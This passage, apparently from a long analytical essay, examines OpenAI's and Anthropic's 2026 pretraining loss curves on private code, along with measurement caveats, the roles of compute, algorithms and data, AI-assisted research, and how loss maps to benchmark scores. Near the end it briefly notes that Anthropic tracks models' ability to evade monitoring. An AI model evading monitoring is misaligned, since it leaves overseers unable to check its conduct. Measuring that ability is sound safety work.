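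The loss can't keep falling at the steep rate of 0.156 a year. Starting from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, it would reach zero in just under five years, which is impossible if the code has any entropy. If the entropy of OpenAI's code were 0.5 nats, the loss would reach that floor in about 20 months. Nobody knows the real figure, and Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki listed the unknown floor among the difficulties with using loss as a limit.

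### Anthropic's curve

On December 4, Anthropic answered with a series of its own. Its author, Jared Kaplan, is the company's chief science officer and was the first author of the 2020 scaling laws. 机器之心 lists these values from the chart:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
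| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | September or November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225 |

The model with the loss of 0.225 is the strongest that Anthropic uses internally. The loss is flat across the three Sonnets, as it is from GPT-4o to o3, probably for the same reason.

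机器之心's figures only partly support its description of the curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, it fell by 0.031 a year if Fable 5.2 is dated to September, as 机器之心 dates it, or by 0.022 a year if it is dated to November 9, when Anthropic announced it. The internal models' loss fell faster, by 0.013 in three months, equivalent to 0.052 a year. From Mythos Preview to the November internal model, the loss fell by an average of 0.043 a year.

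So Anthropic's pace may have doubled, whereas METR estimates a sevenfold increase for OpenAI from released models alone. The table has a 14-month gap before Mythos Preview, and if loss dropped suddenly near the end of that gap, the earlier part of the curve was flatter than the gap's average slope. Three internal models over three months are also very little data for fitting a slope. The safest reading is that Anthropic's loss kept falling while people were debating a plateau, apart from a pause in 2024 and early 2025, and perhaps fell faster in late 2026.

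### Two charts with different scales

Anthropic's latest losses are less than a third of OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean that its models predict text better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a report on a Japanese news site, explains that each company measures loss on its own code, so the texts and their entropy differ.

The units also differ, Faisal reports, and that alone could explain a gap of this size. For example, one company might divide the total loss by the number of tokens and another by the number of characters. If a token of code averages three characters, a loss of 0.904 nats per token is 0.30 nats per character, close to the range of Anthropic's older models.

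A change of unit also rescales the slope, so a fall of 0.156 a year on one chart and 0.043 on the other can't be compared directly. Percentages avoid the problem of units:

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 to the best model released by November 2026 | −15.8% | −15.1% |
| Mid-2024 to the internal model of November 2026 | −19.0% | −19.4% |

The starting points are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month apart. The match is striking but may be a coincidence, because the percentages depend on how much of each loss is entropy. If the entropy were 0.6 on OpenAI's scale and 0.1 on Anthropic's, OpenAI's released models would have removed 47 percent of the divergence and Anthropic's would have removed 23 percent.

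The timing is easier to compare. By April 2026, Anthropic had made more than two thirds of its improvement between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fable 5.2. Most of OpenAI's improvement over the same period came after the break in February 2026. A delay at OpenAI would produce this difference, but a cause that affected the whole industry in early 2026 would not do so by itself.

### Objections to the measurements

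OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small, according to Mowshowitz. If the losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of 2 nats, the standard error of the average over N independent tokens is 2/√N, or 0.02 for 10,000 tokens and 0.002 for a million. A drop of 0.143 is then too large to be noise, though the difference of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 could easily be. All the models are also tested on the same text, so unusually hard files raise every model's loss, and their effect largely cancels out when models are compared.

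A small test set can still be unrepresentative. If the files come from a few projects, a model that has learned those projects' conventions will improve more on this test than on code in general. OpenAI's newer models may have learned such conventions from other company code, even if the test files stayed out of training. If AI systems wrote some of the test code, newer models may also predict it better, because models predict one another's text better than human text.

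The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o probably distorts the curve in the other direction. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the average loss per token. If GPT-4o's tokenizer produced 3 percent fewer tokens on this code, its loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.877 on GPT-4's tokens, and the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which looks close to zero on the curve, would be as large as GPT-4.5's. An uncorrected change of tokenizer could therefore explain part of the plateau, but it is a poor explanation for the later fall. To lower the loss from 0.904 to 0.761 without improving prediction, OpenAI would have had to switch to a tokenizer that produces 19 percent more tokens, against the trend towards larger vocabularies.

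The loss also depends on training details that have little to do with the finished product. 机器之心 summarises several from Kaplan's article, which describes them as ways a company could make its loss look worse under a limit. They include how far the learning rate comes down at the end of training, whether the model also trains on objectives other than next-token prediction, and whether the test text has the same format as the training text. Companies also change these details for ordinary reasons. If OpenAI's older base models finished with a higher learning rate or were trained on code in a different format, part of the fall in loss would come from that. No one has produced evidence that this happened, and outsiders would need the training details to rule it out.

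Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI progress, raised the most serious objection. As Ivanov summarises it, recent models train with more focus on code, so a test on code overstates how much pretraining has improved. If a developer raises the share of code in the training text from a tenth to a third, the same compute will produce a lower loss on code and quite possibly a higher loss on novels. Raschka gives choosing how much code to include as an example of the unglamorous pretraining work that may still bring gains, so developers do adjust this share. Mowshowitz thinks the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement, but doubts it.

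Ivanov compared 19 open models that were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Losses on code correlated strongly with losses on web text, though less consistently for single datasets, so Ivanov concluded that the focus on code doesn't matter much.

This is good evidence that models with a lower loss on code also tend to have a lower loss on web text. It doesn't fully answer Ord, because a correlation doesn't depend on the size of the changes. If each new model cut the loss on code by 0.15 nats and the loss on web text by 0.03, the correlation would be perfect, but the fall on a chart of code loss would be five times as large as on a chart of web text loss. The models also span a wide range of sizes, and larger models predict everything better, which produces a strong correlation even if the newest models have shifted towards code.

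### From company code to web text

Private code has a clear advantage as a test because a model is much less likely to have memorised it than public text. OpenAI was already using this kind of test by the time of GPT-4.5, so it is unlikely to have chosen it in 2026 to get a flattering curve.

The disadvantage is that code is very different from ordinary writing. Much of a program follows from earlier code, as when it reuses a variable defined ten lines before, while a sentence in an essay can continue in many ways. Chinchilla's loss per byte on public code was about half its loss on web pages. A large fall in loss on code could therefore come from following definitions across files more accurately, with little improvement on news stories or forum posts.

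The two curves show that loss on these companies' code was still falling in November 2026, and that the entropy of OpenAI's test code is at most about 0.73 nats on its scale. We have no comparable series for web text from either company. The public figures for other models don't form one, because they come from different tests. The open model Kimi-K2-Base scored 0.638 bits per byte, slightly below Chinchilla's 0.667 on web pages, but in a test that gave it only 512 bytes of context. Ivanov's correlations make it likely that the loss of both companies' models on web text has fallen too, but they don't show how far, or whether it also fell faster in 2026.

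Both charts also plot loss against time, whereas a scaling law relates loss to compute, so we can't tell from them whether the old laws still hold. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. If compute grows by the same factor every year and loss follows a power law towards a floor, the curve should flatten with time. OpenAI's curve steepened instead, so compute must have grown faster than before, or the data or training methods must have improved.

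## Why loss fell faster in 2026: compute, algorithms and data

A developer can lower a model's loss by using more compute, improving the algorithms (the network's design and the training procedure) or training on better text. OpenAI's chart doesn't show how much each contributed to the fall from o3's 0.902 nats to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761. A scaling law can give a rough estimate of how much extra compute the fall would have taken if nothing else had changed.

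### What the fall would have taken in compute alone

Suppose the loss on OpenAI's code follows a power law towards a floor:

loss = floor + k / C^0.154

C is compute and k is a constant. The exponent comes from the Chinchilla law, for a developer who divides compute between model size and text as that law recommends. Ten times the compute then removes 30 percent of the loss above the floor. Solving for compute gives

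increase in compute = [(0.902 − floor) / (0.761 − floor)]^(1/0.154)

| Floor (nats) | Share of the loss above the floor that disappeared | Increase in compute, exponent 0.154 | Increase in compute, exponent 0.093 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 3 times | 6 times |
| 0.5 | 35% | 17 times | 100 times |
| 0.6 | 47% | 60 times | 870 times |
| 0.7 | 70% | 2,400 times | 390,000 times |

Tripling the compute would have been enough if the floor were zero, but no company could have afforded the increase needed if the floor were 0.7. We know only that the floor is at most about 0.73, the loss of OpenAI's unreleased model.

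The exponent is also uncertain, because DeepMind measured it on another kind of text, and OpenAI's private code may behave differently. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.093 on web text and cites an earlier team's range of 0.092 to 0.106. The first row has a further problem, because both exponents describe only the part of the loss above a floor that is well over zero. The 2020 law for compute has no floor and an exponent of 0.05, and it implies 30 times the compute instead of 3 times.

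Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year. If o3 shares its base model with GPT-4o, released in May 2024, the two base models came out two and a half years apart. At that rate, OpenAI would have used 32 times as much compute for the later one. With an exponent of 0.154, that increase would explain the whole fall in loss if the floor is 0.56 nats.

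Algorithms are improving too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of the rate. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency grows fourfold a year, and measurements on open models showed a threefold yearly gain. Fourfold growth in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency are together equivalent to 12 times the compute each year, or about 500 times over two and a half years. That would explain the fall in loss if the floor is 0.67, or 0.58 with an exponent of 0.093.

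If the floor is higher than that, OpenAI has progressed faster than the usual rate since GPT-4o. If the floor is lower, progress at that rate was more than enough to produce the fall in loss, but it doesn't explain why nearly all of the fall came in the last nine months.

### A backlog at OpenAI

gw attributes the timing to OpenAI's two-year failure to scale up pretraining, after which it released the accumulated improvements at once, starting with the base model Spud. gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same base, followed five or six months later. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so there was time for another big run, or for several overlapping ones of increasing size. gw also thinks OpenAI had a compute overhang, meaning more chips than its earlier runs had used.

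Press reports from December 2025 fit this account. They described OpenAI fixing the faults in one pretraining effort and using the lessons for a bigger model. The loss began to fall again a few months later, with GPT-5.3.

gw criticises Cotra, Denain and Cunningham for leaving this explanation out of their analysis for METR. Their later update goes some way towards it. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, METR now says that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. METR suggests that part of the difference arises because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

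Anthropic's curve is the best available test of gw's account, because a backlog at OpenAI shouldn't affect another company. If the backlog were the full explanation, Anthropic's loss would have kept falling at the same rate. Anthropic's released models come close to that, since their loss fell at most about one and a half times as fast after Mythos Preview as before it. The loss of its internal models fell faster still, which fits the account less well. But there are only three internal models, and if they differ in size, that alone could explain much of the fall.

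The backlog therefore probably accounts for most of the difference between the two companies, though a smaller speed-up at both is still possible. The next few models should make this clearer, because OpenAI's loss would fall more slowly again once the backlog ran out. The unreleased model's 0.732 doesn't settle this, since it could be the last of the overlapping runs.

Even if gw is right, a backlog explains only why loss fell faster when it did. The backlog could be unused chips, untried algorithms or better text, and how long loss can keep falling depends on which it is.

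### Less than 10²⁶ operations

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, says people often overestimate how much compute the company's models take, 机器之心 reports. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and many took far less. For comparison, 10²⁶ operations is about 170 times what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022.

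According to 机器之心's summary of Kaplan's December 4 post, algorithms have improved so fast over the past few years that they now account for most of the growth in models' ability, and a model's total training compute has become a much worse guide to its ability than its loss. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

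Can we check this against Anthropic's losses? From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, the loss fell from 0.279 to 0.237 on Anthropic's scale. Suppose that Fable 5.2 is one of the models below 10²⁶ operations, and that the exponent is 0.154:

| Floor on Anthropic's scale | Increase in compute that would explain the fall | Most that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 times | 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations |
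| 0.2 | 140 times | 7 × 10²³ operations |

The figure in the second row is about what Meta used to train the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters. A leading model of 2024 almost certainly took much more, so with a floor of 0.2, better algorithms or text must have caused a large part of the drop in loss. With a floor of 0.1, more compute could have caused all of it. McCandlish's upper limit alone doesn't show that algorithms contributed most. Kaplan knows how much compute the older models used and could make the comparison, but Anthropic hasn't published those figures.

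Anthropic also has a stake in the argument. Laws in California and New York set the threshold for their frontier-model rules at 10²⁶ operations, and the company has campaigned since June 2026 to lower it to 10²⁵. Its case is stronger if frontier models fall below the current threshold. This is no reason to think the statement is false, and a company that wanted to look important would gain more by exaggerating its compute.

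A limit on single runs is also weak evidence of how much compute a company uses in total. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all use a lot of it.

### Better text or better models?

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually combine improvements in the model and in the training text. Patel and Han tried to separate them. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe, which included choices such as the architecture, optimizer and learning-rate schedule, and a public text collection. They then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice.

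At the largest budget, training on 2025 text instead of 2019 text cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Adding separate effects for the recipe and the text explained 88 percent of the variation in scores, so the two gains were mostly independent, and a newer recipe helped about as much on old text as on new. If the gains multiply, six years of progress cut the compute needed by a factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year, well below the usual estimates of three to four a year.

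Training text has improved since 2019. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, draws on scrapes of the whole web. Its makers filtered these with a program they had trained to predict which pages improve a model.

These results don't carry over directly to the loss curves. A filter that selects pages resembling textbooks should help with exam questions, but it could raise the loss on chatty forum posts. Adding code to the training text would lower the loss on OpenAI's test but might do nothing for the ten benchmarks. Patel and Han avoided using loss as their measure for this reason, so their factor of 12 can't be used in the calculation for GPT-6.2 Astra.

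A model trained with 10²⁶ operations also gets ten million times as much compute as their largest model. They think text quality may matter less for big models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre pages too. Strict filtering can even hurt a big model, because it leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat it dozens of times.

They also think their test undervalues better recipes. Much research on models aims to make large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable or preventing chips from running out of memory. Small models don't have these problems, so fixing them brings no gain in a small experiment. In a large run, the extra compute may be useless without the fix.

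If text is nevertheless the main source of progress at large scale, the shortage of human text matters more, because filtering can improve a fixed body of text only so far. Patel and Han say that progress in pretraining would stall if synthetic text added little, though they have no particular reason to expect that.

### Algorithms whose benefit grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues found the same slow progress in small models and propose an explanation. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer and reversed individual improvements, such as those to the optimizer and to how the network tracks word order. Most of these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including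 the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so estimates that do this can be much too high.

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, and the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a loss 3.4 nats above the assumed floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats above it.

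This is what happens when two designs have different exponents. If the loss above the floor falls as 1/C^α with the old algorithm and as 1/C^β with the new one, the compute saved by switching grows as

saving ∝ C^(β/α − 1)

where C is the compute used with the new algorithm. Say α is 0.08 and β is 0.10. The saving then grows as C^0.25, so 10,000 times the compute makes it ten times as large. An algorithm that saves a factor of 2 in a run of 10²⁰ operations saves a factor of 20 in a run of 10²⁴.

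Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 2023 levels of compute and estimated that switching from LSTMs to Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Following the Chinchilla law instead of the 2020 advice on how to divide compute cut it by a further factor of 3.7, and this reduction also grows with scale. Smaller improvements bring the total reduction to a factor of about 3,360, and the two big changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

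The total is a long extrapolation. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, they assumed a floor of 1.9 nats, and small errors in the exponents would change the factor of 352 a lot. They also didn't experiment with text. The finding that savings can grow with scale is more secure than the size of any particular saving. Their results also fit the 2017 finding that better designs lower the loss curve without making it steeper, since most of the changes they tested did that, with the Transformer as the exception.

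This means that the contributions of compute and algorithms to OpenAI's curve can't simply be added up. Suppose the company goes two years without a successful large run, and in that time researchers find several algorithms that help only in large runs. The algorithms would look unimpressive in small tests, but the first successful large run would benefit from all of them, so loss would fall much faster than the small tests had suggested. This would be a one-time gain unless compute kept growing.

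Kaplan's statement that algorithms dominate also depends on the baseline used for comparison. As an example, Gundlach and colleagues use mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. They assume these models are twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at any scale. But as the models get larger, their efficiency relative to LSTMs appears to grow by 63 percent a year, even without any new inventions during that time.

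The distortion may be small in practice. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies compare each new model with the previous generation rather than with a ten-year-old design. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times. If it had tested the new algorithms at the old scale of 10²⁵ operations, the gain might have been 2.5 times. The difference is limited because compute grows only threefold between the two models. If companies published both numbers, readers could see how much of their progress depends on larger runs.

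### How much did AI help?

By 2026, AI systems were doing part of the research that lowers loss, which could be a common cause of faster progress at both companies. The most detailed evidence is about Anthropic, which gave METR extensive access to internal information for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that METR attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

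Tadepalli thinks the true share is less than half. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Here labour includes work by AI. If labour quadruples and research compute stays the same, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. If both quadruple, it becomes four times as fast, and compute accounts for nearly half of that speedup on a logarithmic scale.

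In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson argues that extra labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without a shortage of compute holding it back, and that this refutes the strongest claims that compute is a bottleneck. If Anthropic expanded its research compute at the same time, the doubling is much weaker evidence against those claims. Davidson accepts that compute could become a bottleneck later, especially if much progress comes from algorithms that work only at larger scales.

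AI may not have caused the acceleration at all. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. That was long before AI agents could do much research. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly in late 2025. Each company's scores sped up once, so Anthropic may just have benefited from large-scale RL a year later than OpenAI did.

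That could explain the capability scores, but not the loss curves, because RL after pretraining doesn't change the base model's loss. If nostalgebraist is right, the acceleration that METR studied at Anthropic and the fall in OpenAI's loss have different causes, and we can learn little about pretraining from METR's 80 percent.

There is some direct evidence that AI can help with pretraining. By April 2026, the organisers of the nanogpt speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, had credited four recent improvements to AI agents. But humans found the contest's best-known contribution, an optimizer called Muon, which developers have since used for large models such as Kimi K2. Some of the agents' ideas may also have come from their training text. Patel and Han cite Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find improvements like many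 of those already made to training text just by training models on different selections and comparing the results.

The timing limits how much AI can have contributed to the fall in OpenAI's loss. If Spud was finished around March 2026 and took three to four months to train, OpenAI had to settle most of its design by late 2025. Brockman described Spud as two years of research, and for most of that time AI agents were far weaker than they are now. Agents could have contributed more to GPT-6.2 Astra. Pachocki seems to expect the larger effect in the future. Lorica reports that he thinks AI could contribute to a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027.

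## What a given loss says about ability

GPT-6.2 Astra's loss on OpenAI's code is 0.143 nats lower than GPT-4o's. This corresponds to a drop in perplexity, the effective number of equally likely options per token, from about 2.5 to about 2.1. Such a small difference can accompany a large gain in ability. GPT-4o was mainly a good chatbot, while OpenAI says that its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about GPT-6.2 Astra's loss.

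### Why 0.01 nats can matter

Most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose a model has a total loss of 0.90 and gives a probability of 0.95 to the actual token at 70 percent of positions, such as closing brackets and the names of variables defined a few lines earlier. These positions contribute only 0.04 to the loss, and the other 30 percent contribute 0.86. Even if the model gave every easy token a probability of 1, its loss would fall by only 0.04, so any larger improvement has to come from the hard tokens.

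A drop of 0.01 spread evenly over all tokens raises each probability by about 1 percent, which no user would notice. If the same drop comes from only one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens falls by a full nat, and their probability rises 2.7-fold. Suppose these tokens are the steps in proofs and calculations where a model can go wrong, with one right token at each step, and that a problem takes ten such steps:

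| Probability of getting a step right | Fall in average loss since the first row | Chance of getting all ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.0006% |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.008 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.011 | 35% |

The chance of solving the problem rises from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 3, while the average loss falls by less than half the difference in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Someone testing the model on such problems sees only failures for most of that improvement, then sudden success. According to Weights & Biases, the GPT-4.5 team holds a similar view, that small improvements in loss can produce disproportionately large changes in what a model does.

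The example depends on the whole drop in loss falling on the tokens that matter. A model could get the same 0.011 drop in average loss by learning how OpenAI's engineers word their comments, and it would be no better at proofs.

### Abilities that appear at a particular loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues trained models of different sizes on different amounts of text and compared their scores on a range of tasks. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they had reached that loss through size or longer training. On some tasks, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a threshold. The thresholds also appeared with scoring methods that gave partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring like that in the table can't be the only cause.

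Du and colleagues kept the source of the text, the tokenizer and the network design the same, and they tested the models without RL. AI companies change all of these between models, so the result doesn't show that two companies' models, or even two generations from one company, will have the same abilities at the same loss.

Pachocki nevertheless describes OpenAI's history in terms of such thresholds. 虎嗅网, a Chinese technology site, summarises his account in *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026). GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. Below 0.8, models gained transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when, at a loss of about 0.76, solutions suddenly began to appear one after another in the company's Slack channels. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70, according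 to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI's unreleased model, at 0.732, would reach that range in two and a half to four months at the steep rate METR measured for 2026, or in 8 to 13 months at the average rate since GPT-4.

Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's objection: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". OpenAI attached the abilities to the losses after seeing what the models could do. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't name an ability either. 虎嗅网 adds that nobody knows what the new abilities will be and that current tests may not even cover them. A forecast this loose is hard to prove wrong. It can still be a reason for caution, because a developer who can't tell which abilities the next 0.05-nat drop in loss will bring can't prepare for them.

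The thresholds also rest on little evidence. OpenAI has published losses for 13 models, and those with the lowest losses are also the newest, with the most advanced RL. Mathematical discoveries might have begun at 0.76 because of the loss, the RL, or both together. To find out which, OpenAI would have to give an older base model the same RL as GPT-6.2 Astra and see whether it solved the same problems. The sudden start fits the ten-step example, but it would fit equally well if RL, rather than lower loss, had made each step more reliable.

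### Equal loss, unequal ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI, merges many benchmarks into one score. Its scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI. oaoage lists the AECI scores that Kaplan used to show how far loss and ability can come apart, and Epoch AI's public scores for the same models are within about two points:

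| Model | Loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 (Anthropic's scale) | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 (Anthropic's scale) | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 (Anthropic's scale) | 140 | 142 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but they are 22 points apart on the AECI, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The three Sonnets have the same loss but differ by 10 points. According to Techkoll, Kaplan's explanation is that large-scale RL greatly increased ability but barely changed the loss.

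The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a cleaner comparison because it has said which of its models share a base. It built four releases on the base model of DeepSeek-V3. On Epoch AI's index, the first scored 133 in December 2024, and the last, an update of the reasoning model R1, scored 142 in May 2025. All four have the same base loss, so the nine-point gain must come from later training and from the way the models answer.

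The difference in score between models with similar loss can be larger when they are released further apart. GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, came out 14 months later and scores 21 points higher. GPT-5.2's loss is close to GPT-4's, but it scores 27 points higher.

Part of the reason is that o1 and later reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that this does not lower a model's perplexity. A likely explanation is that most of the uncertainty in ordinary text concerns what the writer chose to say, which no amount of thinking can settle. A benchmark question has a definite answer that a model can reach by working through the steps. A model can therefore become much better at answering benchmark questions without visibly improving at predicting ordinary text.

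Where developers did not use this kind of training, lower loss went with higher scores. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without a long chain of thought. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 nats and the ECI rose by 9 points, or about 3 points per 0.01 nats. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the loss fell by about 0.08 nats and the ECI rose by about 13 points, or 1.6 points per 0.01 nats. These ratios are rough, since OpenAI's methods for later training also improved between the models, but they suggest that a given drop in loss does not correspond to a fixed number of points.

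Pachocki could accept all of these comparisons. On his view, the methods applied after pretraining are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from learning to compress text. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it use that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge to tasks. If they are right, two models with the same loss have the same potential, and the more able one has realised more of it. There is a separate dispute about whether RL can also add ability that the base model lacked. Either way, a developer can't tell from the loss alone how able the finished model is. Kaplan does say that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

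### Nineteen open models

Mowshowitz estimates that a measure of pretraining alone misses "at least half the picture" of progress in finished models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured how much of that progress goes with lower loss and how much happens without it, using models that anyone can download, including their base versions.

Ivanov took every reasoning model that had both an ECI score and an available base model, leaving out only DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the machine. That left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss, corrected it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

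ECI = a + b × loss of the base model + c × release date

Here a, b and c are fitted constants. Loss and release date together explain 90 percent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90). The constant c is 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent range of 4.8 to 9.0. So if two base models have the same loss but the finished version of one came out a year later, that version would score about 7 points higher.

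The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. About half of that gain, 6.9 points or 52 percent (range 35 to 75 percent), would have happened with no improvement in loss.

Ivanov got nearly the same result when measuring loss on web text, code or the miscellaneous mix. Other small changes to the method also made little difference. Larger changes, such as using models from only one developer, sometimes moved the estimate more, but 52 percent stayed within the margin of error each time.

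OpenAI's models provide a rough check on Ivanov's estimate. Between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the loss barely changed and the ECI rose from 147 to 153, or about 9.5 points a year. Given the uncertainty in the two scores, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 15 points a year, which is consistent with Ivanov's estimate but doesn't make it much more precise.

The split between loss and everything else is less certain than the good fit suggests. Developers probably use the most RL on their largest models, which also have the lowest loss. If so, the formula counts some of the gains from RL as gains from lower loss, and the true share of progress at fixed loss is above 52 percent. But pretraining may also have improved in ways that loss doesn't capture, for example through more worked solutions in the training text, and the formula counts this as progress without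 pretraining. The sample also starts after the first reasoning models appeared, so it leaves out most of the initial jump. DeepSeek gained nine points in five months, which is more than a year's progress at Ivanov's rate.

Ivanov concluded that Pachocki's proposed limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress if the estimate also holds for the leading companies, because the other half doesn't depend on loss. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly if a limit left later training as the only way to improve. Developers would then put more effort into RL, which could raise the 6.9 points a year, or they could run out of improvements that a fixed base model can support. The data can't show which would happen, because the developers of all nineteen models were free to lower their loss. According to oaoage, Kaplan is concerned that a shift towards RL could be more dangerous, and Anthropic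 also wants to track overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring and the effect of AI on AI research.

### Why benchmark scores did not speed up as sharply

If loss measured ability directly, OpenAI's scores should have started rising much faster in early 2026, when Cotra, Denain and their co-author found loss falling about seven times as fast as before. Techkoll reports that METR sees no such speed-up then in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index (MCI). Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's main models agree. Scores rose by about 9.5 points a year from o3 to GPT-5.2, and by about 13.5 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. That increase is modest and could be noise. But these scores end before GPT-6, and most of the fall in loss came after GPT-5.5 in April, so they would not show a later speed-up.

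Scores had started rising faster earlier, while OpenAI's loss was flat. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by 6 points a year for models without reasoning, and by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked which best predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models appeared to be the cause. That agrees with the 2024 break that nostalgebraist found in OpenAI's scores.

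Some of the mismatch may come from the ECI scale. A nat has a precise definition, but the size of an ECI point depends on which benchmarks go into the index and how the statistical model combines them. Going from 130 to 140 need not be the same gain in ability as going from 150 to 160. If later points take a larger gain in ability, ability could accelerate while the score rises in a straight line.

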